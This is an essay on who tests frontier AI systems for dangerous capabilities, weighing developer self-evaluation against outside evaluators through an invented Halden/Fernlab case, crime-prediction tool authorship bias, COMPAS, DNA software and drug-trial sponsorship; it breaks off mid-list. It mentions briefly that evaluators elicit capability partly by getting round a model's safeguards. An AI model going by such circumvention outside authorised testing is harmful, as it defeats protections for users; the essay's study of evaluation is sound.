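# When developers produce the evidence that their own systems are safe

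## Who tests a system, and what makes a test independent

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. The companies that build the most capable systems run these tests on each new model (the trained program at the core of a product like ChatGPT or Claude) before releasing it. The results help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. The developer knows the model better than anyone else and can test it before any outsider has seen it. But it has also paid to build the model and earns little from it until release, so it has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

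*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between access and credibility. A company knows its own system from the inside, but readers have reason to discount what it says about that system. Outsiders may have no stake in the result, but they often see too little of the system to judge the risk.

In most places the law leaves testing to the developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because certain instruments offer a choice. Independent checks mostly come from financial supervision and data protection, whose regulators already had such powers, and seldom from rules written for AI.

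### First, second and third parties

First-party evaluation is testing by the developer itself, second-party evaluation is testing by someone the developer hires or contracts, and third-party evaluation is testing by someone independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, treats these as points on a spectrum and criticises policy discussions for dwelling on staff and contractors who test before release. Independent testers are far more numerous, bring expertise that a company may lack, and can respond quickly when a problem turns up in use.

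These terms are often used more loosely than defined here. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts an assessment as third-party if the assessors are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, applies the term to assessors the developers engage. Many of those assessors are second parties under the strict definition. "Outside evaluator" is a safer phrase when the contract is unknown, because it covers anyone who is not on the developer's staff.

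### The parts of independence

Even the strict labels leave out a lot of detail, because a test involves at least six separate powers: choosing the questions, running the test, paying for it, controlling access to the system, interpreting the results and deciding what to publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the leading AI companies currently hold most of this power because they control the data, logs and models.

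One party can hold some of the powers without holding the others. In an invented example, a developer called Halden contracts a nonprofit called Fernlab to test whether Halden's new model can break into computer networks.

| Power | Who holds it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Fernlab | Fernlab writes 40 break-in tasks and does not show them to Halden |
| Running the test | Fernlab | Fernlab's staff do all the work |
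| Paying | Halden | A flat fee, about a third of Fernlab's income that year |
| Controlling access | Halden | Eight working days, with the model's safeguards switched on |
| Interpreting | Both | Fernlab scores the tasks; Halden decides whether the score is high enough to matter |
| Publishing | Halden | Halden may cut passages from Fernlab's report |

Suppose the model completes 9 tasks, fails at 17, and refuses the other 14 because its safeguards block the request. Because Fernlab ran the test, Halden could not have picked easy tasks or miscounted the successes, which gives the result some value. But a score of 9 out of 40 combines tasks the model could not do with tasks its safeguards blocked. It completed 35 per cent of the 26 tasks it attempted, and if someone got round the safeguards, its score on the full set could be anything from 9 to 23. Fernlab explains this in its report, but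 Halden cuts the explanation on the ground that it reveals how the safeguards work. Readers then take the outside tester's low score as a measure of what the model can do, even though nobody has lied to them. Fernlab's director could protest, but that might put next year's contract at risk.

Fernlab controlled the design of the test but hardly anything the test depended on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "design authority" (who decides what to test and how) from "infrastructure authority" (who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to the model). It treats an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue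 their work over time.

Adan and colleagues open with a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in 2025. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the records show no instance of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that control over a test's design, without control over the infrastructure to run it, never gave more than partial independence. This finding follows partly from their framework, which makes the ability to run and repeat tests a condition of independence. Still, credit for contributing to a test is poor evidence that the contributor could have done it alone or published an unwelcome result.

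A developer's control over access is the power that outsiders find hardest to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Conflicts of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, in a 2009 National Academies report. Such a conflict is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For a safety tester, the primary interest is to give the people who will rely on the results an accurate account of the danger. A launch date or a share price would be a secondary interest.

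A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances and does not imply dishonesty. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017) states that a conflict exists whether or not any particular behaviour follows from it. A developer that tests its own model therefore has a conflict of interest even if every engineer on the project is scrupulous. Brundage and colleagues call the conflict inside AI companies structural because the same organisation is racing to release a model and deciding whether it is too risky to release. They describe how this can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a deadline.

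Outside evaluators have conflicts too. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that needs steady work from AI companies has a reason to produce assessments that please them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists freedom from such ties among its criteria for the evaluators it works with, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

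A tester's interests are not only financial. The Institute of Medicine's list of secondary interests, reproduced in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, includes professional advancement, personal recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. An engineer who has spent a year on a safeguard would like it to work, regardless of any bonus. A researcher who has predicted in print that models will soon be dangerous would like to be right. Allegiance to a theory or a community can bias a result in either direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people treat catastrophe from AI as a leading concern. The worry would be that these evaluators exaggerate danger. Neither such ties nor shares in a developer are,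 on their own, evidence that a published result is wrong.

Some scholars resist stretching the term this far. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) argues that a researcher's training, curiosity and commitment to a field are part of the job, and that an interest becomes a conflict only under narrower conditions, including that other people rely on the person's decisions. This limit is sensible, because if caring about the outcome disqualified people, nobody competent could test anything. But people do rely on a safety evaluator's judgement, so a specific stake in one answer, such as a reputation that depends on it, still deserves disclosure. The same applies to the literature on this subject. Several people who call for more outside evaluation work for organisations that provide it, and the Frontier Model Forum, which is more cautious, belongs to the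 companies being tested.

Researchers have measured whether conflicts of interest affect the results of drug trials and evaluations of crime-prediction tools.

### What AI companies test and what they publish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm, or help someone do it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the main kinds. Those that take the fewest resources are sets of questions, on subjects such as chemistry or biology, which a second AI model marks against an expert's scoring guide. In agent tests, the model receives tools and a task with several steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Experts also probe models by hand. The most laborious kind is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools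 such as internet search. All of these depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model to perform at its best. That can mean better prompts, extra training, software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors, or ways around its safeguards. A tester who puts in little effort gets a low score, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common two-stage pattern. The company first tests whether a model is capable enough to contribute to severe harm, for example by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it is, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal teams carry out both stages, and outsiders may check or supplement their work at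 either one.

The level that triggers the second stage is a threshold. The AI Security Institute describes capability thresholds as specific, testable abilities that point to severe risk and should trigger some action. It eventually wants to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. Without that step, a threshold is only a written description, and somebody has to decide whether a given score meets it, as Halden did in the invented case. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors and the head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objects to this arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

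A system card is the report that a company publishes with a model. The company selects the evidence in it, which includes the results of its own safety tests and, in many cards, outside findings. Brundage and colleagues note that some of these findings draw on non-public information, but that public documents of this sort rarely make clear the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news.

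### The case for testing by the developer

Developers' own tests are still useful, and doing away with them would make things worse. Internal teams know how they trained the model, what they changed along the way and where earlier versions failed. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessments can complement internal testing but cannot replace it. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but some people thinking about how to audit the companies share it. According to a comment to the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, internal assessments are necessary both for the company's own purposes and as a trail of records for independent auditors to examine later.

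Developers also have an advantage in elicitation. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended at least basic extra training for following instructions and using tools, along with the best available supporting software, in guidelines it described as informed guesses. A developer can do all of this to its own model, while an outsider needs permission. Thurnherr and colleagues add that some elicitation methods take repeated trial and error on a particular model, so devising the test can require as much access as running it. But elicitation is also where a conflict of interest could do the most damage, because the developer is best placed to find the most alarming result and has the least commercial reason to keep looking for it.

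A developer can test partly trained versions of a model and test again after each change. The AI Security Institute estimated that even its lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its deepest assessments can take several weeks. An outside evaluator who receives a model two weeks before launch may not have time for the deepest assessment.

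Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret, but secrecy is also convenient for them. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first concern is widely shared. In a piece that the AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would still withhold hazardous datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. These concerns are a reason not to publish certain details, but a much weaker reason not to show them to an outsider under a duty of confidence. Companies already share confidential information this way with financial auditors and with the security firms they pay to attack their networks. Secrecy can even favour outside testers. Thurnherr and colleagues observe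 that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks can require classified information, which governments hold and most company staff are not allowed to see.

Liability also gives a company a financial reason to find its product's faults before they cause harm, and handing the tests to someone else could make it less clear who is responsible for a failure. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the company is to pay for the harm. Brundage and colleagues describe the legal standard of care for deploying advanced AI as unsettled, and report that some insurers exclude harms from AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite Steven Shavell's (1983) economic analysis of safety regulation for the point that parties engaged in risky activities know more about the risks than anyone else, yet may still invest too little in understanding or reducing them. Liability is also weakest as an incentive to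 prevent the harms that dangerous-capability evaluations address, because damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed what the developer could pay.

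## Crime-prediction tools: developers' studies compared with outsiders'

Crime-prediction tools, known in the field as risk assessment tools, estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Both their developers and outside researchers have published studies of how well they work, which allows a direct comparison that AI safety testing mostly lacks.

In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* describes two main types of tool. With an actuarial tool, the assessor awards points for facts such as the person's age and past convictions, and the total gives the level of risk. A structured-judgement tool lists the factors an assessor must consider but leaves the final rating to the assessor. Police, probation officers, psychologists and psychiatrists use such tools in at least 44 countries. According to *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*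 (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), the results can influence whether someone goes to prison, for how long, and whether they wear an electronic tag afterwards. The tools typically predict better than professionals' unaided judgement, which predicts poorly.

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) lists the ways designers gain when their tool does well: sales of manuals and scoring sheets, training fees, expert witness work, research grants and a better reputation.

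### Two ways to measure accuracy

The diagnostic odds ratio measures how well a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend distinguishes those who later do from those who don't. After following everyone for several years, researchers divide the number of reoffenders the tool flagged by the number it didn't flag. They do the same for the non-reoffenders, then divide the first result by the second. A tool that flags people at random scores 1, and a better tool scores higher.

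The odds ratio depends on a cut-off, the score at which the tool starts flagging people. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would reach 1.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool overstated everyone's risk by half, its AUC would not change. Researchers seldom test calibration, which is how closely the predicted rates match the actual ones. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in only two of the 36 studies they reviewed. In one of them, a tool for sexual offences predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were.

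### The authorship effect

Singh and colleagues compared designers' studies of nine widely used tools with independent ones. Most papers did not print the counts of correct and incorrect predictions needed for the comparison, so the team asked the researchers for them. The final dataset had 83 studies, containing 104 samples and 30,165 people. Over an average of about four and a half years, 30.9 per cent of these people offended again.

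The pooled odds ratio was 6.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) in studies where the tool's designer was an author, and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in independent studies. Singh and colleagues call this gap the authorship effect.

A tool with twice the odds ratio is not necessarily twice as accurate. If 309 of 1,000 people will reoffend, the same proportion as in the data, and the tool wrongly flags half of the other 691, the two odds ratios imply the following results.

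| | Designers' studies (6.22) | Independent studies (3.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 266 of 309 (86%) | 233 of 309 (75%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 43 | 76 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 346 of 691 | 346 of 691 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 43% | 40% |

The gap between the designers' figure and the independent one matters more to a parole board than to a prisoner whom the tool has flagged. A board that trusted the designers' figure would expect to miss 43 reoffenders but would actually miss 76, while the flagged prisoner's chance of reoffending is about the same on either figure. The gap also widens at stricter cut-offs. If the tool flagged only a fifth of non-reoffenders and the odds ratios stayed the same, it would catch 61 per cent of reoffenders on the designers' figure and 44 per cent on the independent one. If the ratios also hold at every cut-off, they correspond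 to AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.68.

Singh and colleagues found that none of 25 studies whose authors included a designer or translator of the tool carried a statement disclosing this conflict of interest. (Translators often control a tool's use in their own country, so they can have a stake similar to the designers'.) Six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have made a disclosure that the journal did not print.

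### How firm the finding is

The comparison includes only ten studies by designers, which supplied 12 samples, against 92 independent samples. The main analysis left out ten of these 104 samples because they lacked the counts it required. Singh and colleagues estimated that the designers' odds ratio was about 2.3 times the independent one, with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference. But the margin of error is wide, running from about 1.1 times to more than four times.

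The two groups of studies also covered different tools. Three of the nine tools had no samples from designers' studies but supplied 37 of the 92 independent samples. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which its author devised to measure personality rather than predict crime, accounts for 21 of those 37. If it predicts crime less well than tools built for that purpose, it would lower the independent average even if designers were unbiased. Designers' studies also included a larger share of structured-judgement tools, which did better than actuarial tools even in independent studies. Singh and colleagues could not compare results tool by tool because no tool had more than three studies by its designers.

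For actuarial tools, the odds ratio was 5.38 in designers' studies and 2.56 in independent ones. For structured-judgement tools, the figures were 8.60 and 5.07. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own, but designers' studies had the higher odds ratio for both types, and the gaps were not much smaller than the overall one. The mix of tool types therefore probably does not explain the whole difference.

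When Singh and colleagues adjusted for the kind of offence predicted and for the age and ethnic make-up of the sample, the estimated gap grew from about 2.3 times to 2.8 times. The uncertainty grew faster, so the result became borderline (p = 0.08). The adjustment therefore gives no sign that these factors explain the authorship effect, but it does show how little data there was.

The finding is weaker at a higher cut-off. The tools generally sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and the main analysis counted both moderate and high as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted only the high-risk group, the estimated gap shrank to about 1.4 times, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). If designers generally reported better results, the gap should appear at both cut-offs. The data don't show whether it shrank because the sample was small or because the effect is concentrated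 in how designers' studies handle the moderate-risk group.

An earlier comparison avoids part of the problem by looking at only three tools, each studied by both its developers and outsiders. In *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008), Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, its counterpart for sexual offenders, and the Static-99. The correlation between people's scores and whether they reoffended, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.37 in studies by the tools' developers and 0.28 in independent studies. The difference remained when the team left out each tool's original validation study, which would be expected to give the most flattering result. No other study feature they examined explained the variation in results. However, they used only published studies and, as Singh and colleagues point out, did not exclude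 studies of overlapping groups of people.

Based on the two analyses, designers' studies of these tools probably report better results than outsiders' studies. The size of the difference is very uncertain, and "twice as good" is a poor summary of it.

### Bias or better use of the tool

Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey, who designed two of the three tools, answered Blair's team in 2010 with "Allegiance or fidelity?". Fidelity means using a tool as its manual prescribes, with trained assessors, complete information and the kind of people it was built for. Designers' studies may get better results because designers know their tool best and use it properly. Harris and colleagues also reanalysed the evidence, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, and found similar AUCs whether or not a designer was involved. Singh and colleagues object that Harris's team did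 not test the difference statistically.

A thesis by Guy (2008), *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, also found similar AUCs in developers' and outsiders' studies. According to Singh and colleagues, designers of well-known tools supervised the thesis, and Guy inferred that there was no difference because the confidence intervals overlapped, which can happen even when a difference is real. People close to the tools therefore produced both analyses that found no gap, while people who had not designed the tools produced those that found one, so the authorship effect may also be present in research about it.

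Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) did find this pattern in studies of the Level of Service tools, which Andrews and Bonta created and which are among the most widely used in North America. Predictions were more accurate when the investigators had an allegiance to the tool, and also when researchers followed people for longer. Average correlations rose from the 0.20s to the 0.40s as the two factors combined. Andrews and colleagues suggested that allegiance stands in for how faithfully an agency puts the tool into practice. They had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, though they did not have to publish the pattern.

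Fidelity, or how closely assessors follow a tool's instructions, is a plausible cause of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results. A research summary from Palo Alto University notes that research projects tend to train their assessors, check that they agree with one another, and retrain or replace those who do not. Assessors in prisons and courts face pressures that those in research projects do not. In-Mind reports that their scores shift towards the side that hired them, even on factual items such as the number of previous offences. Studies it cites found that assessors also override the tool in 33 to 74 per cent of sexual-offence cases, which usually makes predictions worse.

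Singh and colleagues tried to test whether fidelity explained the gap. Neither the assessors' training nor the agreement between them accounted for it, and authorship remained significant alongside each. But training in the tool was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples, and many papers did not report who carried out the assessments. They accept that they lacked the detail to examine fidelity properly, so their result counts against the explanation but does not rule it out.

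Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, suggested another way to narrow down the cause. If the gap arises while assessors are scoring people, it should be larger for tools that leave more to the assessor's judgement. If it is no larger for those tools, it probably arises later, when researchers analyse the data and decide what to report. In Singh's data the gap was, if anything, a little larger for actuarial tools, which leave the least to judgement. That would point to analysis and reporting, including the possibility that designers do not publish disappointing studies. Singh and colleagues instead suggested that departing from the strict instructions of actuarial tools reduces accuracy more, and that designers are the least likely to depart from them. There were too few designer samples for the pattern to support either explanation strongly. Lilienfeld and Jones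 would have preferred the neutral term "investigator effect", because "allegiance" assumes a cause that nobody has established.

The cause of the gap matters much less for deciding whether to rely on a tool than for judging its designers. If fidelity explains the whole gap, the designers have honestly reported how the tool performs under the best conditions. But a court whose assessors are rushed and partly trained should still expect performance closer to the independent figure.

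A designer's skill and a designer's interest both raise the measured accuracy of a crime-prediction tool. In dangerous-capability evaluations of AI, skilled elicitation makes a model look more dangerous, while the developer has an interest in making it look safe. These effects could partly cancel out, so similar scores from a developer and an outsider would not show that the developer's interest had no effect.

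### Later reviews, and reviewers with tools of their own

Fazel and colleagues reviewed 11 tools used to inform sentencing and found 36 validation studies with 597,665 participants. Twenty-seven of the studies were independent, but they covered only 177,711 people, so about 70 per cent of the participants were in studies that involved a tool's developers. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 participants, AUCs ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.75.

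Some tools had no independent evidence. Only their developers had validated the Ohio Risk Assessment System and OASys, which probation officers in England and Wales use routinely. For two others, the Indiana Risk Assessment System and the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, the review found no eligible validation study by anyone. One reason for the lack of independent studies is that government agencies fund most of this research, and many of them commission the developers to do it.

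Fazel and colleagues report that studies involving developers typically gave higher AUCs, and describe this as further evidence of authorship bias. They did not test the difference formally, and smaller studies also tended to give higher AUCs. The two factors can coincide, as in the Static-99's highest AUC, which came from a small study involving the tool's developers. The review therefore supports the earlier findings but does not measure the gap. It also defines independence fairly narrowly, by whether a study's authors helped to develop the tool, so a study could count as independent even if the developer had paid for it.

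The reviewers Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe have an interest of their own, because they helped develop OxRec, a rival tool that predicts violent reoffending after release from prison. The review mentions OxRec as an example of a better-quality tool and cites an AUC of 0.76 from the developers' own paper introducing it. The review's main analysis includes only independent studies, so it would have excluded this figure. The review's closing statements name its funder but do not mention the reviewers' connection to OxRec.

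Later tests of OxRec suggest why the exclusion is a good rule. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71. This is within the range the review gives for the older tools, though the studies covered different people and offences, so ranking the tools would be unsafe. Before the researchers recalibrated OxRec, actual reoffending was two to three times the rate it predicted. They reported this openly and attributed it largely to a broader definition of reoffending, which included offences that the police only suspected. Fazel and Fanshawe were on this team as well. Fazel is also an author of the Dutch test, *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (2019), and of one in Tajikistan, *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From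 Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* (2022).

None of this undermines the review's main figures, which leave out OxRec and follow a plan the team registered in advance. But people who know enough to review a specialised field have often developed tools for it, and a rival developer has a reason to notice bias in everyone else's studies. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), which Fazel also co-wrote, does declare his part in developing another tool.

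Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. They restricted their main analysis to independent studies with at least 100 patients, where the pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Both recent reviews thus set developers' studies aside because of the authorship effect, and neither measures that effect again. The most detailed estimate of it is still the one from 2013, which included 12 samples from studies by the tools' designers.

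Some newer tools have little or no outside evidence. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that nobody had independently studied how well FOTRES predicts reoffending. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* reports that the lead developer of the TRAP-18, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of violent extremism, is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. That review adds that developers commonly do the early studies of a tool because they have the expertise. This becomes a problem when agencies adopt the tool and no independent studies follow.

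### COMPAS

The American company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which courts and corrections agencies use to score defendants and offenders. COMPAS was the subject of the best-known dispute about a crime-prediction tool, though the dispute had little to do with its AUC. In 2009 Northpointe's researchers published a study of 2,328 people on probation, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.80 for different groups and outcomes. Fazel and colleagues found only one independent study of COMPAS with more than 500 participants. It followed 25,009 people on parole.

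In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, and that the tool's AUC was about equal for both groups.

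Both sides' calculations were broadly correct. Other researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both standards of fairness at once. A team of criminologists reanalysed the Broward County data, criticised ProPublica's methods and found an AUC of 0.71, in line with the company's own studies. One of the criminologists, Christopher Lowenkamp, had helped to build a competing tool. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS's predictions were right about 65 per cent of the time. Untrained people recruited online did about as well after reading a short description of each defendant, and so did a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

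Outsiders largely confirmed the overall accuracy that the developer had reported, but they also asked who bears the errors and whether something much simpler would do as well. AUC measures neither, so a developer could report it accurately for years without either issue coming up. ProPublica needed the scores and a record of what happened afterwards, but not the formula, which Northpointe kept secret.

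### Software that interprets DNA mixtures

That kind of check is much harder for the DNA-analysis programs that courts also rely on, such as TrueAllele and STRmix. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, these programs calculate how much more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. Researchers studying a prediction tool can eventually find out who reoffended, but nobody may ever learn for certain whose DNA was in a crime-scene sample. Testers therefore have to prepare mixtures in a laboratory from known people's DNA, and the results apply only to similar mixtures.

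In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that the developers of programs for analyzing DNA mixtures had carried out most of the published validation studies. It called for testing by groups with no connection to the developers. It judged the evidence adequate only for mixtures of, broadly, up to three people in which the person in question had contributed at least a fifth of the DNA. Developers disputed those limits and pointed to further validation work.

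In a draft review released in 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, found too little public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of the methods, including the software. Forensic laboratories run their own validation tests before using a program on real cases, but many had not published the underlying results, so independent reviewers could not check them.

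## Drug trials: sponsored results compared with independent ones

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to groups, called arms. One arm receives the drug under test, and another receives a placebo (a dummy pill) or a different drug. Chance makes the arms alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, so if one arm recovers better, the treatment is the likely reason. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking what. Researchers who hope the drug works are therefore less able to influence the scores than designers are in a study of their own crime-prediction tool.

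Companies pay for most trials of their own drugs because they need the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends three to five controlled trials before it considers a new antidepressant proven. After approval, companies run more trials to set their drug apart from competitors and to give their sales staff results to cite. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds about 70 per cent of all trials. Public funders would struggle to take over. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that the drug and device industry funds six times as many trials as the US federal government.

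The sponsorship effect is the tendency of studies paid for by a product's maker to favour that product. Counting favourable results is not enough to measure it, because companies may also differ from public funders in which drugs they test and what they compare those drugs with.

### The average gap

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. It covers 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

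| What the studies reported | Relative risk, sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on how well the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A relative risk is one share divided by another. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked well, a relative risk of 1.27 means that about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

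The interval for the harms figure is so wide that sponsored studies could report favourable results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often. The harms result is the least certain part of the review and the closest counterpart to an AI safety test, which looks for harm rather than benefit.

Part of the problem is how results are written up. The last row shows that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, so readers who skipped to the conclusions were more likely to be misled.

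An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), gave an odds ratio of 4.05. Much of the difference between this figure and the later review's relative risk may come from the choice of measure. If 91 per cent of sponsored studies and 72 per cent of the others favoured the product, the relative risk would be 1.26 and the odds ratio 3.9, close to the figures in both reviews.

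The search by Lundh and colleagues ended in February 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* offers a more recent but narrower comparison. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. These were all heavily cited trials, which are probably more likely than most to report a success, and the comparison includes no trials free of industry funding.

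### Quality checks and the case for sponsored trials

To assess the risk of bias in a trial, reviewers of medical research use standard checks of whether patients were assigned truly at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether the blinding held, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report leaves out some of the outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these except blinding, where the sponsored studies did better. Similarly, in the 2003 review, none of the 13 studies that examined methods reported that industry's were worse.

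The gap exists even though sponsored trials score at least as well on formal quality checks. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias must come from something the checks don't cover. The checks mostly don't assess a trial's choice of question, and they don't establish whether the rival drug was a strong competitor, whether patients took enough of it, or whether the company left another trial of the same drug unpublished. The 2003 review named poor choice of comparison and unpublished trials as likely explanations.

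A defender of the companies could argue that much of the gap comes from the choice of drugs and research questions rather than from bias. A company choosing where to spend $35 million will favour drugs it expects to work. Public funders also ask different questions. Clinical Trials Arena reports that cancer trials with US government backing were more likely to examine whether patients could manage with less treatment, and to study childhood or rare cancers. Comparing all sponsored trials with all others mixes the effect of the funding with the effect of the question, and the Cochrane figures cannot fully separate the two.

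Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias. The paper uses a case study to show that one can't simply assume industry-funded studies produce different results. That is a fair warning against dismissing a particular trial because of who paid for it, but a single case can't rule out an average difference across thousands of trials. A better test of the objection is to compare trials of the same drugs that differ only in their sponsor.

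### Rival companies testing the same drugs

Several companies that sell newer antipsychotics (drugs for schizophrenia) have paid for trials against one another's products. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of which had company funding. They took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials and masked the drugs' names and doses. Two physicians who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug its abstract favoured. They found that 27 of the 30 abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favoured the sponsor's drug.

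Eli Lilly makes olanzapine and Janssen makes risperidone. All five of Lilly's trials comparing the two favoured olanzapine, while three of Janssen's four favoured risperidone, according to Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*. Each company may have believed its drug was better, but they could not both be right unless their trials measured different things, so companies' tendency to back promising drugs cannot explain the contradiction. Across all the drug pairs that Heres and colleagues compared this way, 18 of 21 reports favoured the sponsor's product.

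Two members of the team then read the full reports for features that could have tilted the results. They found many in the doses:

- Research from the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg, but some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg.
- Competitors often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

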